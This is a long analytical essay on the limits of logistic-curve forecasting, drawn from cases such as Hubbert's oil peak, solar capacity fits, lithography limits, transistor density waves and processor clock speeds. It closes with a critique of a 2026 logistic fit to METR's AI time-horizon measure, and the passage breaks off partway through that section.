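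Even the 0.13 in year 30 is there only because a logistic curve never equals zero. If the second wave depends on an invention made in year 35, it adds nothing before then, and no better data or fitting method could reveal it. Waiting for the inflection point helps when the problem is early data, but it doesn't help here.

### Hubbert and US oil

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, forecast that US oil output would peak by about 1970. He took his ceiling from expert estimates of how much oil the country would ever produce, not from a curve, though the forecast is often cited as a triumph of curve fitting. He started with 110 billion barrels on land, raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion offshore.

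Yearly oil output has to begin and end at zero, and the area under its curve has to equal the total ever produced. Hubbert drew the curve for the United States on a grid where each rectangle represented 25 billion barrels, so a total of 150 billion allowed six rectangles. Past production had already filled slightly more than two. Output was still rising, and he had to leave room for a long decline as the fields ran down, so the peak could be no more than a few years away. He put it at about 1965.

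Hubbert also drew a curve for 200 billion barrels, in case his first total was too low by the equivalent of eight East Texas oil fields. Raising the ceiling by a third delayed the peak by only five years, to about 1970, which helps explain how he could get the date nearly right without knowing the total accurately. According to *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023), he drew these curves by hand and formally adopted the logistic equation only in later work.

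US output did peak in 1970, but the predicted height was less accurate than the predicted date. The higher curve peaked at 3.0 billion barrels a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, while actual output reached 3.5 billion. Output then fell for 38 years, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008.

The second wave came when drillers combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which made it profitable to extract oil from shale and other dense rock. Output passed its 1970 peak in 2018. In 2025 it averaged a record 13.7 million barrels a day (EIA, *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026*, 2026), or about 5 billion barrels for the year. The lower 48 states, excluding the Gulf, supplied 83% of that output (based on figures in EIA, *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record*, 2026). Most of the new oil therefore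 came from territory that Hubbert's estimate had already covered. By 2021 the country had produced a total of 239 billion barrels, well above even his higher estimate.

Hubbert knew that a second wave was possible, because his paper describes one in Illinois. Early prospectors there relied on the few places where bedrock showed through the glacial soil. They had found most of what they could by about 1910, and oil output then declined for 25 years. In 1937 oil companies began exploring with the seismograph, which maps buried rock using vibrations, and by 1940 output had reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert expected a third wave there. His example of a state with a single main peak was Ohio, where output had declined since the 1890s, but by 2019 Ohio's output had passed that peak.

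Hubbert's single curve gave a good date for the first peak in output, but it couldn't show whether another would follow. Deming therefore goes too far in arguing that the curve had no predictive value once Hubbert had conceded that output could peak more than once. Hubbert had defined his total as oil that producers could extract by the methods of his day. He expected better methods to make the decline after the peak gentler, and did not foresee a new, higher peak.

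Other forecasters have tried to estimate the total from the production record instead of using a geologist's estimate. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model* reports that curves with totals from 150 to 600 billion barrels fit past US output almost equally well, with r² values (1 is a perfect fit) between 0.9946 and 0.9991.

Even a completed curve doesn't necessarily show how much of a resource there was. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite coal output, which closely followed a symmetric rise and fall. Output fell because demand dropped rather than because the coal ran out.

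For the world, Hubbert used a total of 1,250 billion barrels and put the peak at about 2000. A survey from a few years earlier had put the total at about 1,000 billion, but new discoveries had since raised the estimate for the Middle East from 155 billion to 375 billion. Later forecasts of an imminent world peak also failed, including one from 1998 in which Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected it shortly after 2000. Sandberg and colleagues plotted the peak year given by each of many such forecasts against the year it was made, and they point out that not all of the forecasts came from fitting a curve. These failures therefore count against estimates of the world's oil in general as well as against the logistic.

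### Solar power

The best-known ceiling for solar power did come from a curve fit. Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, used least squares to fit logistic curves to the world's solar and wind capacity from 1997 to 2015. The table compares their ceilings with capacity at the end of 2025, from IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026). (IRENA is the International Renewable Energy Agency.)

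| | Fitted ceiling, 95% range (GW) | Capacity in 2015 (GW) | Capacity in 2025 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 314–397 | 229 | 2,397 |
| Wind | 640–832 | 433 | 1,291 |
| Both together | 1,218–1,633 | 662 | 3,688 |

Solar capacity is now six times the highest ceiling in the fitted range. The world added 514 GW of solar in 2025 alone, which is more than that ceiling.

Warning signs were visible at the time. The fit put solar's inflection point in 2013 or 2014, just before the data ended, as S-curve fits often do. When Hansen and colleagues added the solar industry's forecasts for the next few years, the ceiling roughly doubled, to 665–851 GW.

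They had a reasonable argument for trusting the method. Fitting only data from before 1985, they had obtained ceilings for nuclear power and European hydropower within 20% of the eventual levels. But both had passed their inflection points by 1985, so the test showed only that the method works on curves that have already bent. (The full nuclear fit has held up well. Its ceiling was 364–376 GW, and IRENA counts 407 GW in 2025.)

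The appendix to their paper lists European and world solar capacity separately, and subtracting one from the other shows what the world total concealed.

| Year | Growth in Europe | Growth in the rest of the world | Growth worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 72% | 85% | 75% |
| 2012 | 34% | 69% | 43% |
| 2013 | 15% | 93% | 38% |
| 2014 | 9% | 56% | 28% |
| 2015 | 10% | 47% | 29% |

In 2010 Europe had three quarters of the world's solar capacity, so the end of its boom sharply slowed world growth. Capacity elsewhere was still growing by about half each year. The world total was the sum of at least two curves, but the fit used only one. Fitting them separately would have shown that much of the global slowdown came from one region, though it would not have given the right ceiling, because growth outside Europe was slowing too.

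Growth in world solar capacity then hardly slowed for a decade. It was 29% in 2015 and 27% in 2025, though the world started 2025 with ten times as much capacity as it had at the start of 2015. A forecaster who extended the 2015 growth rate would have predicted about 2,840 GW for 2025, which is 18% too high. Exponential fits can also be unreliable. Hansen and colleagues fitted one to the whole record, and the middle of their ranges for it implies roughly 6,200 GW, more than two and a half times the actual figure.

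Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, had already argued that the data could not justify choosing a logistic over an exponential. Hansen and colleagues had treated each year as an independent observation and found a statistically significant fall in the growth rate of wind power. Rypdal found that departures from the trend lasted about four years, so two decades of data amounted to about five independent observations. He also refitted the logistic to the logarithm of solar power consumption, which gives early years as much influence as recent ones. The fit kept improving as he raised the ceiling, and the best fit had no ceiling.

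Rypdal preferred a power law, in which the percentage growth rate falls in inverse proportion to time. Such a curve keeps rising without a ceiling, so a falling growth rate alone does not show that a ceiling exists.

An earlier draft of *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred* (Rypdal, 2017) showed that adding the 2016 figure moved the ordinary logistic fit markedly. Hansen and Aksnes (2017) replied in *Interactive comment on “Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred”* that the 2016 data strengthened their finding of a slowdown in wind and solar combined. But they agreed that there were "huge uncertainties" about the future path and that only future data would settle it.

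The 2017 paper put the ceiling for European solar at 95–104 GW. Capacity had reached 110 GW by the time of Madsen and Hansen's *Outlook of solar energy in Europe based on economic growth characteristics*, which again reported clear signs of saturation.

Forecasters can make a similar mistake without fitting a logistic. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes scenarios for solar power in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, based on assumptions about policy, costs and demand. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how edition after edition showed yearly additions levelling off or even shrinking, while the world kept installing more. If additions had stayed at their 2015 level of 51 GW a year, solar capacity would have been about 740 GW in 2025, less than a third of the actual figure. The IEA's scenarios are conditional on their assumptions, so they aren't forecasts in the same sense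 as a fitted ceiling, but they were also too low.

### Optical lithography

In optical lithography, chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive resist. From 1977 onward, experts repeatedly predicted that the technique was about to reach its limit. They based these predictions on physics and engineering judgement, without fitting a curve. For *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) interviewed more than a hundred people in and around the industry to find out why the limit kept moving.

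The smallest feature a machine can print is given by a standard formula from optics:

smallest feature = c × wavelength / A

Here A is the numerical aperture, a measure of the size of the lens, and c depends on the quality of the lens and the resist. Around 1980, experts took c to be 1 and the shortest practical wavelength to be 0.24 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). They believed A could not go much above 0.167. With these values, the formula gives a limit of 1.44 microns.

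They had two reasons for the limit on A. The leading machines focused light with mirrors, and mirror systems with a larger aperture were very hard to build. A larger aperture also reduces the depth over which the image stays sharp above and below the wafer's surface. This depth is 0.5 × wavelength / A², and chipmakers wanted it to be at least three times the smallest feature. With c equal to 1, the depth divided by the feature size is 0.5/A, which falls to 3 when A reaches 0.167.

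The physics stayed the same, but engineers then changed the equipment and the process. New machines used glass lenses instead of mirrors, and Nikon and Canon found ways to make those lenses much larger. Chipmakers learned to control focus so closely that a depth of focus equal to the feature size was enough, which allowed A to rise to 0.5. Better resists and process control lowered c. The table shows the formula's results for these values, with the wavelength held at 0.24 microns.

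| Change | c | A | Limit (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions around 1980 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Tighter control of focus | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and process control, in factories | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| The same, in laboratories | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The formula was correct throughout, but the numbers experts put into it reflected the equipment and habits of their time. Henderson found that people in the industry had worked with these numbers for so long that they mistook them for physical constants. The limit of 0.167 was fair for machines with mirrors, but it was a mistake to apply it to optical lithography as a whole.

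By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected chipmakers to start replacing optical lithography within three or four years. That forecast failed too. The expected successors used X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, and IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. But *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* (Pease, 2005) reported that neither had displaced optical machines. Part of the difficulty was that the required feature size kept shrinking. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a replacement had to print features of about 0.1 microns.

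Henderson also points out that if X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, anyone could have explained its end by the wavelength of light, and the predicted limit would have seemed a law of nature. Her case shows that a limit derived from physics can depend on assumptions that have little to do with physics. It isn't evidence of how often such limits fail, because she chose a technology already known for outlasting its forecasts.

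### Adding curves after the fact

When a technology exceeds its estimated ceiling, a defender of logistic forecasting can always explain the excess by adding another curve. Each added curve has three more constants to fit, and a sum of enough logistic curves can match almost any rising data series. A close fit from such a model is therefore even weaker evidence for a ceiling than a close fit from a single logistic curve.

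Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took this objection seriously. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they looked for the Fairchild or Intel chip with the most transistors per square millimetre. They compared models using the corrected Akaike information criterion, which gives lower, better scores for a close fit and penalises extra constants. An exponential with one change of growth rate scored -26, two logistic waves scored -40, and six waves scored -46.

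The penalty makes this better evidence than a close fit alone, but it doesn't remove the problem. To find starting values for the six waves, Burg and Ausubel used a program that looked for rapid growth followed by several flat years and gave preference to the flat periods, so waves were partly built into the method. They say that estimating each wave's timing directly from the data reduces the risk of overfitting, but choosing constants by inspecting the data is still a form of fitting.

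They also link the waves to inventions, which would be good independent support if the dates agreed, but some don't agree very well. For example, they associate Intel's 80486 processor, released in 1989, with a wave whose midpoint the fit places in 1999.

Even if all six waves are real, they are a warning about ceilings:

| Midpoint of wave | Ceiling (transistors per square millimetre) |
|---|---|
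| 1966 | 18 |
| 1972 | 350 |
| 1980 | 2,800 |
| 1991 | 31,000 |
| 1999 | 680,000 |
| 2008 | 8–10 million |

Each new ceiling was 8 to 22 times the previous one. A forecaster in 1985 who had fitted the first three waves perfectly would have put the limit at 2,800, but by 2013 density was about 3,000 times that limit. Over a long period, a series of waves like this can look much like steady exponential growth. *The real cost of sequencing* similarly describes decades of exponential progress in computing as the sum of many S-curves.

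Burg and Ausubel then fitted one more S-curve through the inflection points of the six waves, and concluded that density may level off after one or two further waves. They fairly call this a "speculative leap", since the curve is fitted to six points that are themselves estimates, and its ceiling is as hard to determine as any other. At least one further rise had already begun elsewhere in the industry. In 2019 Cerebras announced a chip with 1.2 trillion transistors on about 46,000 square millimetres, or 26 million per square millimetre, well above the sixth ceiling.

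Once growth in the current wave has clearly passed its inflection point, a multi-wave model can estimate where that wave will level off if nothing new arrives. That estimate may be all a company needs to decide whether to invest in the current method or look for another. If the next wave has already begun, its early data show how fast it is growing but reveal little about its ceiling.

The model can't predict the date or size of a wave that hasn't started, and neither can multi-wave models of AI progress. The midpoints of Burg and Ausubel's waves are 6, 8, 11, 8 and 9 years apart, but predicting another wave after a similar gap assumes that someone will find another way to shrink transistors. To forecast the ceiling, one needs to know whether that will happen.

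Evidence about the next wave of growth has to come from outside the growth record. Geologists knew that the whole Illinois basin might contain oil before anyone explored it with a seismograph, but an output chart from the 1920s would not have shown that possibility. Such evidence can also mislead. X-ray and electron-beam lithography both worked in the laboratory and had wealthy backers, but the growth expected from them came from better lenses and resists instead.

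## When do logistic forecasts work?

Logistic forecasts work when forecasters estimate the ceiling from evidence other than early growth data, or when growth has already slowed so much that little of the curve remains to be predicted. If neither condition holds, forecasts can still be reasonably accurate a few years ahead, because the ceiling has little effect over so short a period.

### When the forecaster knows the ceiling

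The share of households that own a product cannot exceed 100%. Sandberg and colleagues note that a known ceiling leaves one fewer parameter to fit.

The three early readings used before, 1.961, 7.407 and 24.24, come from a curve with a ceiling of 100. Suppose again that the last reading is wrong by 10%. A forecaster who knows the ceiling can plot ln(y / (100 - y)) for the last two readings and extend the line through them, while one who doesn't must estimate the ceiling from all three readings. The table shows their forecasts for the next three readings.

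| Steps ahead | True value | Ceiling known, reading 10% low | Ceiling known, reading 10% high | Ceiling estimated, reading 10% low | Ceiling estimated, reading 10% high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 49 | 62 | 41 | 82 |
| 2 | 84 | 77 | 88 | 51 | 180 |
| 3 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 54 | 260 |

With a known ceiling, the error shrinks to about three points by the third step. With an estimated one, it keeps growing. (The advantage disappears if the supposed ceiling is wrong, for instance because a third of households will never want the product.)

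Telephones are a favourable real case because a forecaster can at least reject an implausible ceiling. *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), another comparison by Meade and Islam, used 25 records of telephone penetration from 15 countries. They fitted 17 models to 20 years of data and measured the root mean square and percentage errors over the following 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and a version of the logistic that starts from the latest observation significantly outperformed more complicated curves. This was a back-test, so it doesn't show how well anyone forecast telephone penetration at the time.

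In the 1960s Frank Bass, who devised the Bass curve, published a forecast based on early sales of colour televisions in the United States. He predicted that yearly sales would peak in 1968. Manufacturers expected more growth, but sales levelled off in 1968 and 1969 and fell in 1970, a recession year. The forecast was a useful warning for anyone planning a factory. But sales passed the old peak in 1971 and kept rising. Some of the later sales were replacements and second sets, which the Bass curve leaves out, but many households were still buying their first colour set. The share of American homes with a television that had a colour one rose from about 40% in 1970 to about 70% five years later.

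### A substitution that ran to completion

A share forecast can work well when the new technology can replace the old one, as it could in steelmaking, one of Fisher and Pry's examples. The basic oxygen furnace, which blows oxygen through molten iron, finishes a batch in about 40 minutes, while the open-hearth furnace it replaced took most of a working day.

Of the American steel made by these two processes, basic oxygen furnaces produced about 20% in 1965 and 57% in 1970. Extending the straight line through those two points gives:

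| Year | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 88% | 76% |
| 1980 | 97% | 84% |

The forecast was right about where the change was heading. American steelmakers closed their last open hearths in the early 1990s. But the change took longer than forecast, probably because owners had little reason to scrap furnaces that still worked.

The 100% ceiling also held only because the market included just these two processes. Electric furnaces, which melt scrap, were growing at the same time. The basic oxygen furnace's share of all American steel levelled off at about 60% in the 1970s and has since fallen to roughly 30%. A forecaster who had applied the same method to total steel output would have been badly wrong.

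Synthetic rubber, which Fisher and Pry also included, never fully replaced natural rubber. Natural rubber still supplies nearly half of the world's demand, partly because truck and aircraft tyres need its strength and resistance to heat. Rubber differed from steel because the old product had uses that the new one couldn't take over, and an engineer could judge that better than a forecaster could from a chart.

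The fitting method also matters. *Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery* recommends a straight-line fit early in a substitution and a direct fit of the curve later. This is probably because the logarithmic scale used for the straight-line fit stretches both ends of the curve. A one-point error at a share of 98% moves the plotted point about 18 times as far as a one-point error at 50%, so a few noisy figures near the end can tilt the whole line.

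### When growth has slowed, or the cause of slowing is known

Once a quantity has clearly passed its inflection point, the data constrain the ceiling directly. This is why Hansen and colleagues' logistic ceiling for nuclear power came within about 10% of 2025 capacity, while their ceiling for solar was far too low. To check that a curve has bent, a forecaster can refit it without the last few years of data and see whether it predicts them. *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* recommends short-term forecasts as a test of whether a growth model is appropriate. Passing this test is stronger evidence for the next few years of the forecast than for the ceiling.

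A forecaster who understands the damping can sometimes calculate the ceiling before growth slows at all. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives epidemics as an example, because their course depends on how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many people can catch it. In the simplest model, each case would infect R others in a population with no immunity, and everyone mixes freely. If z is the share of people eventually infected, the average person is exposed to R × z infections over the whole epidemic and escapes them all with probability exp(-Rz). Therefore

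z = 1 - exp(-Rz)

which gives 58% of the population when R is 1.5, 80% when R is 2 and 94% when R is 3. None of this requires a bend in the case counts.

A survey of immunity would also have shown the difference between the two simulated epidemics described earlier, whose early case counts were indistinguishable. The calculation still assumes that people's behaviour stays the same, but in 2020 lockdowns and voluntary caution changed their behaviour within weeks.

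### Growth curves against other methods

In *Technological growth curves* (1993), Peg Young compared the forecasts of nine growth curves. She grouped the data sets by their characteristics to see which curve forecast each type best, and proposed using those characteristics to choose a curve before fitting it. In their review, Meade and Islam reached the compatible conclusion that no single diffusion model is best for every process.

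These comparisons mostly assume that growth is S-shaped. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, instead of following one smooth S-curve.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues compared how well several models forecast the performance of 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. One was their own model, which predicts jumps in performance and the waits between them. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, held back the last five years of the record, and used the models to forecast those years. The table shows median errors on a logarithmic scale, converted into the factor by which a typical forecast missed.

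| Forecast | Median error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps and waits | 0.20 | 1.22 times |
| No change from the last value | 0.24 | 1.27 times |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 1.31 times |
| Bass | 0.28 | 1.32 times |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 1.36 times |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 times |

The logistic was clearly more accurate than the exponential here, but less accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Its lead over the exponential also disappeared when Sood and colleagues added further information to the models, such as the number of competing technologies. The exponential's error then fell to 0.30, and the logistic's was 0.31. In this second comparison, the logistic was the best model for 5 of the 25 technologies, the exponential for 1 and the jump model for 10, counting ties.

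The "no change" forecast did well partly because five years is shorter than many of the waits between improvements. In the jump model, the average wait is about 20 years for incandescent lamps and 14 for gas-discharge lamps, but just over one year for magnetic storage. A decade without improvement in a lamp was therefore ordinary, and a forecaster who took it for a ceiling would often have been wrong.

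Sood and colleagues also found that S-curves generally forecast better when fitted to all the technologies together, with data from the others informing each curve, than when fitted to each technology alone. Most published ceilings come from fits to a single technology.

### Exponential trends in cost

The largest back-tests of technology forecasts covered cost and did not include logistic curves. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For every possible starting year, they fitted each formula to the data before that year, forecast later costs and measured the error in the logarithm of cost.

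Two formulas did best. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two give nearly the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it usually does. A third formula, which combined them, fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. A close fit to past data was no better a guide to the future for cost formulas than for S-curves.

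*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that Wright's law has only a slight advantage over Moore's law. In the vast majority of cases, forecasts from both laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Knowing how many units have been made therefore does little to reduce forecast errors when a trend breaks.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far such forecasts can be trusted. They made 6,391 forecasts of cost for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from only the five latest yearly changes. In their model, a shock to cost lasts, so the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. The squared error then grows roughly in proportion to

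τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used. The first term comes from new shocks piling up, and the second from a slightly wrong estimate of the trend. With m = 5, the expression is 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year one, so the typical error roughly triples. With m = 16, the twenty-year figure falls to 45.

The real errors grew at about this rate but were larger than the simplest version of the model predicted, because good and bad years tend to cluster. Farmer and Lafond could therefore give their forecasts a tested margin of error. For solar panels, they expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be above its 2013 level. Published logistic ceilings rarely come with a comparable margin of error.

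Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction in exponential forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, as one would expect if some technologies were nearing a limit, but these longer forecasts were based on few technologies.

The sample also favours continued progress. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster partway through those records could not have known which technologies to drop. The result is decent evidence that steady cost declines tend to last, but weaker evidence about whether a particular decline will.

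### Processor clock speeds

The clock speed of a processor is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 66 megahertz in early 1993 and 1.5 gigahertz in late 2000, a growth rate of about 50% a year. Extending that trend gives nearly 8 gigahertz for late 2004 and almost 90 for late 2010. The actual speeds were 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and under 4 in 2010. Intel's desktop chips first reached 6 gigahertz in 2023, and only in short bursts.

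A logistic curve would not have given much warning of the plateau. Between late 2000 and late 2002, clock speed doubled to 3.06 gigahertz, or 43% a year, close to the earlier pace. A logistic through the 1993 and 2000 speeds with a ceiling of 3.8 gigahertz would have taken almost four years to show the same increase. Clock speed kept growing at nearly its earlier rate until it was about 80% of the way to the plateau, then almost stopped. This pattern resembles Sandberg and colleagues' example of damping that begins late much more than the logistic's gradual slowing.

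Engineers could see the problem in the physics. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if voltage falls in step with transistor size, smaller chips can run faster without getting hotter. The table shows what happens when chipmakers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old length and raise the clock speed to match.

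| Multiplied by | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

By the early 2000s chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Heat per square centimetre would then double with each generation. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned a chip designers' conference that, if existing trends continued, processors would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor within a few years.

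Even after the limit was known, Intel kept planning faster chips, and it did not cancel a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 until October 2004. The 3.8-gigahertz version already gave off about 115 watts of heat from a chip little more than a square centimetre in area.

The limit applied only to clock speed. Chipmakers put several processor cores on each chip instead of raising clock speeds, and total computing power kept growing. Someone who correctly forecast that clock speeds would level off could still have wrongly predicted that computers would stop getting faster.

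### The airspeed record

The official airspeed record rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,332 km/h in 1965, or about 6% a year. At that rate, aircraft would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, around 2000. Instead, an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft set the current record of 3,530 km/h in 1976.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the record as three or four generations of technology, each improving until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. It argues that a smart engineer could have calculated the last generation's limit and a smart economist could have foreseen that nobody would pay for the next one.

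The engineer's calculation is short. Air that a fast aircraft brings almost to a stop heats up, and its temperature (in kelvin) is

T × (1 + 0.2 M²)

where T is the temperature of the outside air and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, where the air is at about -57 °C, this gives 117 °C at twice the speed of sound and more than 1,000 °C at five times. Aluminium weakens well before 200 °C, so the SR-71's builders used titanium. Its engines could accept air at up to 427 °C, and the formula reaches that temperature at about 3,550 km/h, within 1% of the record.

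That ceiling applied to one engine, much as Henderson's early limits for lithography applied to machines with mirrors. The rocket-powered X-15, which a bomber carried into the air, had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, so faster flight was physically possible. Cost and demand better explain why the record lasted. Each further gain in speed needed new materials and engines, satellites could photograph the ground without risking a pilot, and airlines never found enough passengers to make even Concorde, at 2,200 km/h, profitable. An economist could have investigated all of these factors in 1965, but the speed chart would not have shown any of them.

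### Why the curve alone cannot settle it

Clock speeds and solar power would have misled a forecaster in opposite ways. In 2002 the growth in clock speeds showed little sign of slowing, but two years later it was nearly over. The growth rate of the world's solar capacity had fallen sharply by 2015, which looked like an approaching limit, but the rate then held almost steady for a decade.

Forecasters cannot tell a low ceiling from a high one using early data, so the data support a forecast of continued growth no more than a forecast that growth will soon stop. Farmer and Lafond's results give some reason to expect a steady fall in cost to continue for another decade, but that reason comes from the history of many other technologies. To say more about a particular technology, a forecaster has to find out what could limit it, such as heat in a processor, the number of households still without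 a product, or the supply of chips, electricity and data for AI.

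## Did a curve fit show that AI progress passed its inflection point in 2025?

No. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress, and concluded that it had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Their curve implied that the measure would level off between three and four hours. One AI model had exceeded that before their paper appeared, and by November 2026 the best models had reached about a working week.

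### METR's time horizon

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times.

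If h is the model's horizon and t is the time a person needs for a task, METR assumes that the model's chance of success, p, follows

ln( p / (1 - p) ) = β(ln h - ln t)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. (This is a logistic curve too, but it relates success to the length of the task and implies nothing about how h will grow from year to year.)

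Success varies a lot between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has no built-in maximum, unlike a test score, which cannot pass 100%. Any estimate of its ceiling therefore has to come from the bend in the data, as with aircraft speed.

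METR introduced the measure in March 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of the best models released since 2019 lay close to a straight line (r² = 0.98), with a doubling time of about seven months. METR concluded that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

METR decided against a logistic curve because it saw no sign that growth was slowing, and because fitting one to data from only the left side of the curve gives an unstable estimate of the ceiling.

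### A logistic curve through 15 models

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) challenged that decision. It used least squares to fit the usual three-parameter logistic curve to the 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27 squared minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes.

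The fit's ceiling was not reported, but on a logistic curve it is twice the height at the inflection point. The fit put that point at 6 June 2025, between the releases of OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. METR estimated time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Doubling those figures gives a ceiling of roughly 3 to 3.7 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was already at 2 hours 42 minutes, so the curve left less than an hour of further growth.

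Ge and colleagues presented this result to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast of their own. They called continued exponential improvement plausible and acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either possibility. The later version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract argues that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

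The modest version of the claim is reasonable. METR's r² of 0.98 is an in-sample fit, and as Feller showed in 1940, such a fit doesn't establish what process produced the data. The stronger version requires evidence that growth was slowing, and the logistic fit provides very little of it.

### Two curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth might stop. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, began a series of models trained to reason through a problem step by step before answering. They suggested that the underlying models had been levelling off by then, and that reasoning had kept overall growth going. Their second model is

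horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and γ1 and γ2 set their importance. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

They proved a general result about a simplified version that multiplies several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The percentage growth of a product is approximately the sum of the percentage growth of its parts. If two parts each grow by 5% a month, the product grows by about 10%. When the first part levels off, growth drops to 5%, and when the second does, it stops. Growth can therefore continue long after one part has reached its limit, much as successive waves kept chip density rising.

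This is a sensible way to think about AI progress, but the number of parts matters more than anything the fit can estimate. A third source of improvement would postpone the plateau, and Ge and colleagues say that judging whether to expect such a source requires knowledge of the field.

The fit also gives weaker support to the two-part model than it seems to. They compared three versions of it:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
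|---|---|
| Both parts logistic | 204 |
| Both parts flexible (splines) | 512 |
| Both parts exponential | 2,875 |
| METR's single exponential | 340 |
| Single logistic | 27 |

They took the first three rows as a sign that logistic growth was more plausible than exponential growth. But METR's single exponential is a special case of the version with two exponential parts, with the contribution of reasoning set to zero. A more flexible model cannot fit worse than one of its special cases if both are fitted to the same target.

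It did more than eight times worse here because the models were fitted to different targets. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the successes and failures on individual tasks, and METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. The table reports every model's error in squared minutes, but only the single logistic was fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that the comparison is entirely in-sample.

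### Why the last few models decide the result

When a fit's error is measured in minutes, the early models have almost no effect on the result. GPT-2 had a horizon of a few seconds, so a curve can be wrong about it by a factor of ten and still be off by less than a minute. An error of 10% on GPT-5 is 14 minutes, and squaring the errors widens the difference.

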